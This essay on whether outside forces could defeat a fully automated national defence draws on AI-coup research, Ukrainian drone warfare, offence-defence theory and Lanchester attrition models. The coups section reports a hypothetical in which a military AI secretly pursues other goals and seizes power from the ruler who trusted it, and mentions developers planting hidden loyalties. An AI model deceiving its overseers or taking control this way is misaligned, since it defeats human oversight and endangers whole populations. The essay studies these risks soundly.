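# Conventional military intervention against a fully automated national defence

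## The question and the kind of defence it imagines

A fully automated national defence (an automated defence, for short) is a hypothetical armed force in which machines do the sensing, shooting, moving and resupplying, with no need for human soldiers. No state has one, but many have parts of one, and the full-scale war that Russia began against Ukraine in February 2022 has moved both armies some way towards it. The question is whether an intervener, meaning an outside state or coalition whose forces people still lead, could defeat a country defended this way. Nobody has tried, so any answer has to rely on indirect evidence from theory, models, the fighting in Ukraine, recent air campaigns and older wars.

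### Where the question comes from

The question grew out of a worry about domestic politics. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a state. They start from the fact that every ruler so far, dictators included, has needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can leak, strike or refuse. They regard people's reluctance to carry out illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power throughout history, and replacing people with machines would remove it. A military robot is "loyal" only in the sense that its makers have set it up to obey a particular person, but the ruler does not have to do anything to keep that loyalty, and it does not fade when he becomes hated.

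Davidson explained how the old check works in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI-risk podcast AXRP, drawing on *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh's study of military coups. On Singh's account, soldiers in a crisis want above all to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so each acts on what he expects the others to do. Plotters seize radio stations to convince the army that the coup has already succeeded, because soldiers who believe this will go along with it. A sitting ruler should face a similar risk, since his army may stop obeying him once soldiers expect one another to stop. Davidson also mentioned a military regime in Ghana that handed back power in response to widespread discontent. Robots that follow a programmed chain of command don't act on such expectations, and a ruler who had also automated his ministries and factories could withstand a general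 strike.

Someone could get such an army without an elaborate plot. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and can insist that new systems obey him. Militaries have never required drones to check whether an order is legal, and a confrontation with a rival power gives everyone a reason to hurry. Forethought lists other routes, including hidden loyalties built in by a developer, hacking, and secretly building a private robot force. It adds that automating part of the army could be enough, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest stood aside.

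The remedies in the report include spreading control of military AI over several commanders, buying it from several suppliers, auditing it for hidden loyalties and fitting hard-coded off-switches. These have to be in place before a takeover attempt. If they fail, foreign force may be one of the few checks left. This is an inference from Forethought's argument, not one of its recommendations, and Davidson is uneasy about it. He told AXRP that already autocratic countries such as China and Russia run a very large risk of this kind of takeover, and that avoiding it sometimes felt "a bit hopeless" to him, but that he wasn't excited about promoting one country's intervention in another's affairs. He had little faith in the milder option of refusing to sell advanced AI to autocracies, which he thought would only work until China could supply them. It therefore seems worth knowing whether an intervention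 could work, whether or not attempting one would be wise.

The commander might also turn out to be an AI. Davidson described a ruler who believes that his AI is obedient, puts it in charge of the robot army, stages his coup and then loses power to the AI, which was misaligned, meaning that it had been pursuing other goals all along. An intervener would meet much the same drones at the border whether a person or an AI commanded them, but if an AI did, there would be no ruler whose capture could end the conflict.

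### Remote control, supervision and full autonomy

"Automated" covers a wide range of arrangements. Under remote control, a person steers the machine, or at least picks each target, over a radio, cable or satellite link. The typical example is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap attack drone whose pilot sees through its camera. Under human-supervised autonomy, the machine can find and attack targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Under full autonomy, the machine needs no further human action after it is switched on.

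The Pentagon defines its categories in nearly the same way, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explained in 2026. Its lowest category, the semi-autonomous weapon, attacks only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, but it may do much of the flying itself. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators chose the final targets on their screens, but the quadcopters could correct their course after losing the pilot's signal, and they set off their own charges on impact. Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025, can reportedly perceive, select and attack a target with no operator involved.

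A weapon's place on this scale depends on policy as well as engineering. The American company Anduril sells Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets and hunt in coordinated groups, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator still makes the final decision to attack. A government less concerned about keeping that human decision could presumably field very similar hardware without it.

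A fully autonomous weapon need not be sophisticated. Israel's Harpy drone was finding and destroying radar emitters without help in the early 1990s. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that the usual definition, a weapon that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, covers missile interceptors and even landmines. They keep a version of it as a base and want users to add details for each purpose. The usual definitions also leave out much of what an army does. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, the directive behind the American categories, does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it excludes a robot lorry full of ammunition. A minefield is a fully autonomous weapon, but it would be useless as an army. The test for a national defence is whether the entire chain, from spotting an intruder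 to reloading afterwards, can run without people.

### The defence, layer by layer

The first layer consists of sensors: radars, cameras, microphones, satellites and reconnaissance drones. Machines already do much of the work of sorting the data they collect. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes Project Maven, a Pentagon project begun in 2017 that used neural networks to recognise and classify targets in masses of battlefield data. Ukraine has used software from the American company Palantir to combine commercial satellite images with secret intelligence. Individual drones now do something similar. Martyshchenko, reporting in Ukrainian for Radio Svoboda, quotes an enthusiastic user who says the AI picks out a target a kilometre away and draws a box round it when the human eye may not see it at all. People still place the radars, move them to avoid bombing, repair them,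 and judge whether a target the AI has marked is a tank or a decoy.

An integrated air defence system links radars, missiles and command posts into one network. Shooting down missiles is among the oldest jobs that people have given to machines, because it leaves so little time to think. Drones have made the job much bigger. Russia sends large numbers of one-way attack drones, long-range machines such as the Shahed that destroy themselves on their targets, and some of the newer ones have jet engines. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said in December 2026 that his forces were downing 80 per cent of the jet-powered kind, and he called the remaining fifth a "bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). An intervener can accept losing four in five expendable drones, but no air force could send crewed aircraft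 at that loss rate.

Ukraine's air defence also employs a surprising number of people. Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that helicopter crews hunt Shaheds, and that by October 2026 Nova Poshta, the country's largest private delivery company, was shooting them down too. An automated defence would need a machine for each of these improvised jobs.

Machines have advanced fastest in the strike-drone layer, at least in numbers. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, put drones' share of battlefield strikes at over 95 per cent (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Ukraine set aside around 30 billion euros in 2026 to buy nine million drones, according to Kryzhanivska. Neither figure separates out the drones that fly themselves. Both armies use AI-powered drones, and on 2 December 2026 Russia hit Kyiv with drones that guided themselves (Kakissis,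 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). Kryzhanivska added that week that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator. Yet the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026), in *Without GPS and constant communication*, concluded that AI can navigate, recognise targets and correct course through jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator. Both reports can be right, because a drone may complete one attack alone while people still choose the area, fit the warhead and work out why earlier drones missed.

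Ground robots are unmanned vehicles, driven remotely or by their own software, that carry supplies, evacuate the wounded or fight. Kryzhanivska describes them as becoming more autonomous, and Fedorov has called for an "Army of Robots", which suggests that Ukraine does not have one yet. An automated defence would rely on them for tasks that aircraft do badly, such as searching a cellar or holding a crossroads for a month. Davidson told AXRP that robots replacing soldiers one for one were a simplification, and that he expects hundreds of different AI systems to run hundreds of kinds of equipment. An intervener would then have many more connections between systems to attack, and the defender would have many more systems to keep working together.

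Supply and repair is probably the layer furthest from automation. Software already helps with planning. The American military built a program called DART in the late 1980s to schedule the transport of people and supplies, and newer AI forecasts when equipment will need maintenance, as the Belfer Center notes. But people still load vehicles, charge batteries, replace motors and dig equipment out of the mud. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour once mass-produced, but concedes that robots able to match people at all tasks would require significant technical progress.

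Command, finally, means setting the aims that the rest of the defence serves. Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems process images and intercepted communications to propose targets, and Palantir's Maven Smart System has become a central part of NATO's intelligence work. Usually software recommends and an officer approves, though an officer who has only seconds for each recommendation may add little. This may change. Kakissis reported that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had warned that AI might be taking the lead in battlefield decisions by 2027. Someone would still have to set the aims, and in an automated defence that is the ruler, perhaps with a handful of technicians, unless a misaligned AI has taken his place.

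### Strike, removal and occupation

An intervener might want any of three things, and "defeat" means something different in each.

A strike succeeds if it destroys selected targets, such as a drone factory or a data centre, with losses the intervener will accept, and if the damage lasts long enough to matter. It requires a gap in the air defences lasting minutes or hours. The ruler may be safe throughout, and if his factories are also automated, he may quickly replace what was destroyed.

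Removal means killing or capturing the ruler. It succeeds only if it also changes who controls the machines, which is where an automated defence differs most from a human army. Officers who hear that the president is dead can decide for themselves whether to keep fighting. Machines may continue with their last orders, stop operating, or pass to whoever holds the access codes, depending on choices that engineers made years earlier and that the intervener may know nothing about. A raid could go as planned and still leave the country just as dangerous to enter, whether the ruler's son takes over or nobody does.

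Occupation means taking and holding the country so that the intervener's people can use its roads and run its towns. It requires control on the ground for months or years, and a few surviving drones that could never have stopped a strike can make daily life impossible for the occupiers. Occupation does not guarantee the ruler's removal, since he or she can flee or go underground. Failure at one aim also does not imply failure at another, since a coalition with no hope of occupying a country might still be able to bomb it at will. Evidence that an automated defence can stop a column of tanks is therefore relevant to occupation but has very little bearing on the other two aims.

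### How good the defender's AI is, and how evidence can mislead

The AI in question is about as capable as that of late 2026, or somewhat better. Forethought wrote about systems that surpass top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, but a defence planned by an AI far beyond any human general is a different question. The political half of Forethought's scenario still holds up reasonably well with weaker AI. Davidson thinks a leader could seize power through loyal military robots without a brilliant AI adviser, because the strategy is so obvious. The technical half is less plausible, because today's machines cannot do all the work of an army, especially the manual work. "Somewhat better" therefore has to include robots good enough to load, repair and carry.

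The only available evidence comes from partly automated forces, so it can mislead in either direction. It may make the machines look more capable than they are, because people make up for their faults. Crews retune radios when the jamming changes, and mechanics build one working drone out of two broken ones. Just Security lists unanticipated interactions with the environment, hacking and unintended attacks among the known weaknesses of autonomous weapons, and a fully automated force would have nobody on the spot to notice these problems. Forethought adds a weakness that human armies lack. If one AI project designs most of a country's systems, most of them may share a flaw, and an intervener who found it could disable much of the force at once.

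The evidence may also make automation look weaker than it would be, because people limit what the machines can do. Remote control fails when the link fails. In November 2026 new speed restrictions on Starshield, a satellite service that Ukrainian forces depend on, disrupted helicopter crews and jet interceptors hunting drones. Kryzhanivska wrote that after three days every mission that used the service had reportedly failed. An interceptor able to find its target alone would have depended less on the link. A ruler with an automated defence would also avoid most of the limits that come from relying on people: trained pilots are scarce, officers wait for permission, soldiers run away, and some governments forbid their weapons to do what the hardware allows.

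These errors are unlikely to cancel out, because they affect different layers. People contribute most to supply and repair and cause the most delay in choosing targets. An automated defence might well shoot faster than either army in Ukraine but run out of supplies and working equipment sooner.

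## Offence-defence theory and what it predicts about drones

Political scientists were debating whether the weapons of a period favour attack or defence long before attack drones existed. Their theory helps identify what determines whether an intervener would beat an automated defence, but it can't settle the question. It deals mostly with taking territory, so it is a better guide to occupation than to a strike or a removal.

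### What the balance measures

Much of the theory goes back to a 1978 article by the American political scientist Robert Jervis, which *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) treats as the foundation of the subject. For Jervis, defence has the advantage when it is easier to hold land than to advance, destroy the other army and take its land. He separated two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its enemy spends on attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait.

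Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined the offence-defence balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes $3 million of attacking forces to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, the balance is 3:1. They treated the advantage of striking first as a separate matter.

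The outcome of a war depends on how much each side can spend as well as on the offence-defence balance. A coalition that can spend ten times as much as the defender should still get through if the balance requires it to outspend the defender 3:1, but not if it requires 20:1. A rich coalition facing a middling dictatorship could therefore accept a balance that would be hopeless against China.

Jervis thought that the offence-defence balance depends mainly on geography and technology. Anything that makes the attacker cross more ground, slows him down or exposes him on the way helps the defender. He also listed some human factors, which would work differently in an automated defence. Invaders usually find conquest harder the deeper they go, because their supply lines lengthen, they must leave garrisons behind, and nationalism makes the defenders fight harder. Jervis noted that this fails when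 people don't care about their state and only want to end up on the winning side, and that the defender may then be unable to recover from its first defeats. Robots would lack nationalism, but they also would not change sides after a lost battle, so an intervener could not count on an early victory to bring down the rest of the defence.

Critics of the theory object that most weapons serve both sides. Between the world wars, the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga joked that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive. An FPV drone can also serve both sides, since its short range suits a defender but advancing infantry can carry it forward. Jervis conceded that the line is blurred but replied that some things are still clearly defensive, above all fortifications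 and other systems that cannot move. Glaser and Kaufmann's definition avoids some of this difficulty because it compares the cost of the whole forces needed for a given task, which doesn't require classifying the drone as offensive or defensive.

The other objection, that nobody can measure the balance before a war, has a good deal of history behind it.

Before 1914 most European leaders expected attackers to win quickly, but trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage. Britain and France then expected that advantage to last, and Germany proved them wrong in 1940. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, early analyses suggested that $20,000 missiles had made half-million-dollar tanks a poor buy, but later studies of the war cast doubt on this. Much current writing about cheap drones and expensive tanks repeats the argument of those early analyses.

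Glaser and Kaufmann answer that critics have exaggerated the difficulty. Their approach assumes that each side uses its forces about as well as it could, so a general's blunder doesn't count as a change in the balance. This approach is less useful for a new weapon, because an analyst has to know the best way to use it, and armies are still learning that for drones. Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, applied indicators derived from Glaser and Kaufmann to Taiwan and concluded that drones can help it by raising an invader's losses and complicating the invader's supply, provided that Taiwan can buy them cheaply, keep producing them and adapt its doctrine.

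### Force employment, and whether machines could learn it

Stephen Biddle, an American defence scholar, argued in *Military Power* (2004) that how armies use their weapons matters more than which weapons they own. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues summarise his argument in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), which builds on his book. Shortly before the First World War, guns became so much faster and more precise that being seen in the open was deadly. The armies that coped used what Biddle calls the modern system of force employment. Troops use cover and camouflage, spread out, move in small groups that can act independently, and fire to keep the enemy's heads down while others advance. Infantry, armour and artillery make up for one another's weaknesses. On a larger scale, commanders defend in depth, hold reserves and mass their forces only in chosen places. Biddle contends that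 these techniques sharply reduce vulnerability even to twenty-first-century weapons and sensors.

The 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh, a mountainous enclave inside Azerbaijan, fits this account well, despite its reputation as a drone war. Calcara and colleagues describe Armenian troops moving in large groups, in the open, in daylight and without air defence, even for days after the drone strikes began. Armenia lost about a third of its tanks. The most important battle, for the town of Shusha, took place in fog that kept Azerbaijan's drones from taking part. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces soldiers walked for five days through forests and ravines, climbed the cliffs and fought at close range against about 2,000 defenders who had tanks. That might encourage an intervener somewhat, although an automated defence could have enough sensors to cover every ravine.

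Dispersal should be the easiest of these techniques for machines to master. Officers struggle to control widely scattered soldiers, and frightened people tend to bunch together, but drones can be left in a crate in a barn without other units nearby or an officer to motivate them.

A ground robot can sit in a cellar with its motor off for weeks, but a drone in flight has much less cover. Calcara and colleagues explain that air defences are harder to protect and hide than infantry. A gully that shields a soldier from bullets does little against a guided bomb from above, and a radar reveals its position whenever it searches the sky. Even when the radar is off, aircraft can detect the unit's radio traffic or the heat of its generator. Better software could switch the radar off and move the unit sooner, but the radar would still be detectable while searching.

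Coordination is probably the hardest. Calcara and colleagues stress that the modern system requires skilled people to carry out many tasks in strict order under time pressure, and they criticise the view that drones simply replace soldiers. *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that people still piloted most drones in Ukraine and that the drones were not broadly networked. Autonomy has advanced a good deal since then, so these findings describe 2024 and don't establish a limit on what machines can do. *Mosaic Warfare In Ukraine* attributes much of Ukraine's effectiveness to scattered, low-cost systems with fast links between sensors, decision-makers and shooters, but also finds weaknesses in how well the systems work together and how well their communications survive.

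An army must teach every recruit to use cover, but a ruler whose software had learned this once could copy it to every machine he owned, which no army has been able to do. An intervener with a professional army would then lose much of its usual edge in skill. However, the machines would share the same flaws, as Forethought warned.

### Why numbers may help the attacker first and the defender later

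A single ratio such as 3:1 implies that if $3 million of attacking forces can beat $1 million of defences, $6 million can beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe use the example of a wall along a border to show why this need not hold. Half a wall is of little use because attackers can walk around it, so the second half is worth much more than the first. France did not extend its Maginot Line of fortifications along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940.

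In their model of an invasion, the attacker can strike at any of N points along a front. The defender can't tell which he will choose, so it spreads its force, D, evenly, with D/N at each point. The attacker concentrates his force at a few points, up to a maximum of M at each, because troops who crowd together get in one another's way and make an easy target. Defenders fight from cover, so the attacker needs B times their strength to break through. If he sends a force *a* against a point that *d* defenders hold, the force that gets past them is *a* − B × *d*, or zero if that is negative.

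Garfinkel and Dafoe plot an example with ten points, a required ratio of 2:1 and a maximum of one unit of force per point. Their formula gives these results when both sides have equal forces:

| Force on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Force that breaks through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |

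When both sides go from one unit to two, the attacker benefits, because it can open a second breach while the defender's extra force is still too thin to close either. By four units the thicker line outweighs the extra breaches, and at five nothing gets through. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern "OD-scaling", for offensive-then-defensive. A much more detailed 1991 model by Biddle and others, with several dozen parameters, produced the same pattern.

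In the last row, an attacker can fit only one unit into a point, and half a unit of defenders is enough to stop it, so an attacker with fifty units would also fail. In general, no attack can break through once D reaches N × M / B, however much the attacker spends. This is the theory's best case for an automated defence, because a ruler who could build enough machines would no longer need to match a coalition's budget.

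Drones plausibly make the line easier to close. A drone that can fly to the next sector covers several points, which in effect lowers N. With five points instead of ten, the line closes at half the force. Drones also lower M by making it dangerous to mass forces. Kasapoglu, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argues that the traditional method of concentrating armour, infantry and artillery at a decisive place no longer fits emerging patterns of combat. The effect on B is less clear, because the intervener would also have drones and could use them to find and destroy the defenders before the assault.

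Surprise also matters. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, a long Allied deception campaign kept German forces spread across many plausible landing sites. The Allies then massed on five beaches, one of which, Sword, was already congested. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that with much larger forces on both sides, Germany could have defended every plausible site more comfortably. A defender with cheap sensors and drones all along its coast might come close to that situation, and would be harder to deceive about where the invading ships were heading.

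The model allows only one round of fighting, which is an important weakness for this purpose. When the line has only just closed, an attacking wave and the defenders at that point destroy each other. A second wave that arrived before the defender had refilled the gap would get through unopposed. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspected that more rounds would not usually change the basic pattern, but they had not explored this in depth. A closed line probably stays closed only while replacement machines keep arriving, so factories and transport matter as much as the number of drones at the front.

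Missiles follow a different pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever saturate the air around a target with interceptor missiles, because the interceptors would interfere with one another. If an attacker fires A missiles at a ship and the defender spreads D interceptors evenly among them, the expected number of hits is Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A), where P is the chance that an interceptor destroys its missile and Q is the chance that a surviving missile hits the ship. If the defender fires one interceptor at each missile and 80% of them work, roughly Ukraine's reported success rate against jet-powered drones, then on average two missiles out of ten get past, or 200 out of 1,000. The ship is far worse off in the larger attack, even though both sides have spent a hundred times as much. Firing two interceptors at each missile would cut the 200 to 40, but would double the defender's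 cost.

Interceptor drones might do better than interceptor missiles. They can hover, coordinate closely and hit several attackers one after another, so a defender might eventually fill the airspace around a target with them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain, and add that it would matter less if defenders turned out to rely mainly on guns or area weapons.

Growing numbers of missiles and drones can help either side, depending on which one is attacking. An intervener benefits when it fires missiles at a drone factory, and the automated defence benefits in the same way when it sends drones against the intervener's ships, airfields and fuel depots. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention a scenario in which millions of cheap drones attack an aircraft carrier and its escorts. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points to a smaller, real example, in which Iran's drones caused trouble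 for American and Gulf forces. An intervener would need ships or nearby bases for almost any operation, so it could have serious trouble defending them before its troops reached the border.

### The dispute over whether drones have changed war

Calcara and colleagues studied the wars in Libya (2019–2020), Syria (2011–2021) and Nagorno-Karabakh and found no support for three popular claims about drones. The claims were that drones favour the attacker by evading air defences, that they let weak states match strong ones, and that they make close combat unnecessary.

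They explain this as a competition between hiding and finding. Since the 1960s, better sensors and missiles have made the air so lethal that aircraft and air defences alike must find the enemy without being found. A drone operating alone usually loses this competition. Azerbaijan's drones succeeded because they had extensive support, including decoys that drew out Armenian air defences, Turkish electronic warfare units, and special forces who marked targets with lasers. A Ukrainian pilot quoted in Lawfare estimated a 90 per cent chance that Russian air defences would shoot down a Gray Eagle, a large American drone.

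*The drone revolution?* criticises the framing of this work most directly. It adopts the division into believers and sceptics but finds that this leaves little room for positions in between. It also argues that most studies of drones' effectiveness focus on American wars of intervention, which are too narrow to yield general lessons. The second criticism doesn't overturn the findings from Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, because they don't come from American campaigns.

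A greater limitation, which Calcara and colleagues acknowledge, is that they studied medium-altitude long-endurance drones. These drones, such as the Turkish TB2, weigh more than 600 kilograms and fly high enough for air defences to detect them by radar and shoot them down with missiles. A follow-up by Calcara, Zaccagnini and colleagues, *Military drones, air defence, and the hider-finder competition in air warfare* (2023), makes the same argument about the same class of drone. An FPV drone is small enough for a soldier to carry in a rucksack, and an argument about the vulnerability of TB2s can't be applied to it without further evidence.

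Later writers have mostly focused on small drones. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, argues that cheap drones create a "mass effect" that undermines the principle of concentrating force. He expects production to accelerate, partly because of Jevons's paradox, the tendency for total use of something to rise as it becomes more efficient to use. The Carnegie Endowment goes further and concludes that the trends in Ukraine, taken together, meet the criteria for a revolution in military affairs, a structural shift in which new technology changes how states generate and use military power. Michael O'Hanlon, an American defence analyst, makes a narrower claim, according to Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force*. He holds that the war in Ukraine has "revolutionized the close fight", with drones replacing artillery and almost ending unobserved movement along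 a static front. The article agrees about the close fight but denies that this amounts to a revolution in how armies should be built.

These positions are more compatible than the argument over the word "revolution" implies. Calcara and colleagues found that large drones do not give attackers an advantage over good air defences, and the later work suggests that small drones make ground attacks harder. Both could be true, and both would be unfavourable to an invader.

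For an intervener, the more important disagreement is about tactics. Salinas and LeVay (2026), in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, warn against technological determinism and recall a historian's remark that the age of cavalry was really an age of bad infantry. Drones may likewise dominate in Ukraine partly because the armies there manoeuvre badly. If so, a better-trained intervener could restore some movement, roughly as Biddle's theory would predict. It is hard to know how much, because we cannot tell from either army in Ukraine how a force with better training and more aircraft would perform against the same drones.

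### What the theory predicts for each aim

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that an offence-defence balance exists only relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors, so each of the three aims needs its own assessment.

If the aim is occupation, the theory favours the defender, and more strongly as the number of machines grows relative to the length of the front. A small country with a huge stock of drones would be the hardest to invade, while a large one with thin coverage might become easier to invade as both sides added forces. If the intervener broke through and took the country, it would become the defender and have to protect every road, barracks and fuel lorry, while the surviving drones could search for gaps. Closing those gaps would take far more force than holding a single front, and the occupier's losses would include people.

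A strike has better prospects, because even a front line that no army can cross gives a factory 300 kilometres behind it very little protection from missiles. The intervener also picks the target and the moment, and with missiles it gains when numbers grow on both sides, as long as it can afford its share. A ruler can respond by surrounding his most valuable sites with interceptors, burying those sites, or splitting production among many small workshops. Splitting production would probably help him most, since each salvo would then destroy less.

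Removal is the hardest to predict. The ruler is one person, so he can surround himself with dense defences at a fraction of the cost of guarding a border, but a single bomb or raiding party that gets through may be enough. If he moves about and hides, the intervener's main problem becomes finding him, and a ratio based on the cost of taking territory is almost no help in predicting how hard that will be. The ratio also leaves out the cost of gaining control of his machines afterwards, which could be larger than the cost of reaching him.

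## Attrition models and wargames

An intervener's losses in breaking a defence depend partly on how fast the two sides destroy each other in combat. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, wrote equations for these rates of loss during the First World War, and analysts still use versions of them. The equations are crude, but they help separate the effects that numbers, quality and resupply would have if an intervener's crewed units fought a mass of drones.

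### Lanchester's two laws

Let A be the number of attacking units still fighting at time *t*, and D the number of defending drones. Each attacking unit destroys α drones a day, and each drone destroys δ attacking units a day. If both sides can aim at their targets, each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it, so dA/dt = −δD and dD/dt = −αA, where dA/dt and dD/dt are the daily changes in A and D.

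*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) divides one equation by the other and integrates to show that αA² − δD² stays constant throughout the battle. If it starts positive, the drones run out first, and if it starts negative, the attackers do. Under this square law, a side's fighting strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. If 1,000 attacking units meet 3,000 drones, each attacker must be nine times as effective as a drone to break even, because the drones' threefold advantage in numbers is squared.

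If both sides fire into an area without seeing individual targets, a larger force also gives the enemy more to hit. The equations become dA/dt = −δAD and dD/dt = −αAD, where α and δ now measure the damage each shooter does per enemy present. The quantity αA − δD then stays constant. Under this linear law, each of the same 1,000 attackers needs to be only three times as effective as each defender.

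The choice between the square law and the linear law can reverse the predicted result. If each attacking unit is six times as effective as a drone, the square law predicts that the attackers are wiped out and about 1,730 drones survive. Under the linear law, the attackers win with 500 units left.

The square law fits a battle in which every unit can find an enemy, aim at it, and switch to another as soon as it is dead. The linear law fits unaimed artillery fire into a wood. It also fits a series of one-on-one duels, because a large army gains little from its size if most of its units are waiting to fight. MacKay adds the case of a small, very effective force facing a huge one. The small force can easily find targets, but most of its enemies can't get a shot at it, so the battle can follow the linear law, at least early on, even though everyone is aiming. Crewed aircraft attacking a country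 full of short-range drones might be in this position.

The two sides in a battle can follow different Lanchester laws. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) describes a mixed battle in which one side fires at an area and the other takes aim. If drones hidden in the surrounding villages attacked a column of vehicles on a road, the column would have to fire at an area while the drones aimed at the vehicles. MacKay notes that the effect of unaimed fire is inversely proportional to the area over which the targets are spread, so a ruler who scattered the same drones over twice the area would halve the effect of the column's fire.

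Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, applied the square law to AI-controlled aircraft in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026). In their example, which ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* recounts, 950 cheap drones beat 300 jets that are each nine times as lethal, because 950² (902,500) is greater than 300² × 9 (810,000). They took the ratio of nine from the Me 262, the German jet fighter of 1944–45, which had about that advantage over the American P-51 Mustang. They suggest that this is roughly the largest edge in quality anyone can expect against a sophisticated opponent. If they are right, an intervener outnumbered three to one in square-law conditions would need about the largest edge it could expect just to draw.

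Large forces used to be expensive, which limited how far anyone could exploit the square law. Burdette and colleagues estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58. At that ratio, 950 of the robotic fighters would cost about as much as 202 J-20s. The researchers also expect AI to help forces hide by coordinating decoys, faking radio traffic and timing movements for gaps in satellite coverage. The intervener would then have to rely more on unaimed fire.

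An intervener can reduce the drones' numerical advantage without better weapons by fighting them one group at a time. If the 1,000 attackers can fight the drones in three successive groups of 1,000, they need to be only three times as effective, even under the square law. MacKay shows that dividing a force into N parts and beating them in turn always cuts its strength N-fold. Drones spread along a border start out divided in this way. Whether they could gather before the attackers defeated the first group would depend on their range, their speed and whether their communications still worked.

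Past battles give the square law little support. According to MacKay, attempts to fit the equations to detailed data from battles such as Kursk and the Ardennes have had only partial success, and the best-fitting versions differ enormously from one battle to another. One analysis he cites, of a range of battles, implies that strength grows with numbers to the power of about 0.7, below even the linear law's 1. With that exponent, the 1,000 attackers would need to be only about 2.2 times as effective as the drones. MacKay concludes that such models are of little use for predicting a particular battle.

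Human armies rarely bring everyone into action at once. Some units wait in reserve, others get lost, and many soldiers take cover rather than shoot. Drones that share targets and attack without hesitation might come closer to Lanchester's square law than any past army has, but nobody has the data to check this.

### Adding replacements

The equations so far describe what *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) calls isolated systems, which receive no reinforcements. An automated defence would have factories supplying new drones. If ρ (rho) is the number of new drones that reach the battle each day, the aimed-fire equation for the drones becomes dD/dt = ρ − αA. The number of drones falls only while αA, the number the attackers destroy each day, is greater than ρ.

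Suppose 1,000 attacking units each destroy 0.9 drones a day, or 900 in total, while the factories supply 450. On the first day the drone stock falls by about 450. But the attackers are also taking losses, and once fewer than 500 units remain, the stock starts to grow again.

The same method that produced the square law gives a new constant, α(A − ρ/α)² − δD². The attackers fight as though they had begun with ρ/α fewer units, because that many are fully occupied in destroying the replacements. For 1,000 attackers against 3,000 drones, with α held at 0.9, the results are:

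| New drones per day | Attackers needed to offset them | Effectiveness ratio needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 90 | 100 | 11 |
| 450 | 500 | 36 |
| 900 | 1,000 | no ratio is high enough |

Real production rates span this range and go far beyond it. In *Hellscape for Taiwan*, a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) study, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) put Ukraine's output at roughly 4.5 million drones in 2025, or more than 12,000 a day. They estimate that Taiwan can make only 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, fewer than 30 a day, although its government wants to reach 180,000 a year by 2028. In the example above, Taiwan's current output would barely affect the battle, while the attackers would have no hope of defeating a defender that produced drones at Ukraine's rate.

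That comparison is too generous to the defence, because most attack drones are closer to ammunition than to soldiers. Lanchester's equations assume that a drone that destroys one vehicle can go on to attack another, but an FPV drone blows itself up. If the defence uses 12,000 a day, it must produce 12,000 a day just to keep its stock level, even if the intervener never shoots one down. An intervener could try to deplete the stock faster by deploying cheap decoys. A fully automated force would also need many of its machines for jobs other than fighting. MacKay considers a force whose fighting units become more effective in proportion to the number of support units behind each of them, and finds that it is strongest when half its units are in support, so on that assumption an army of 3,000 robots should send only 1,500 to fight.

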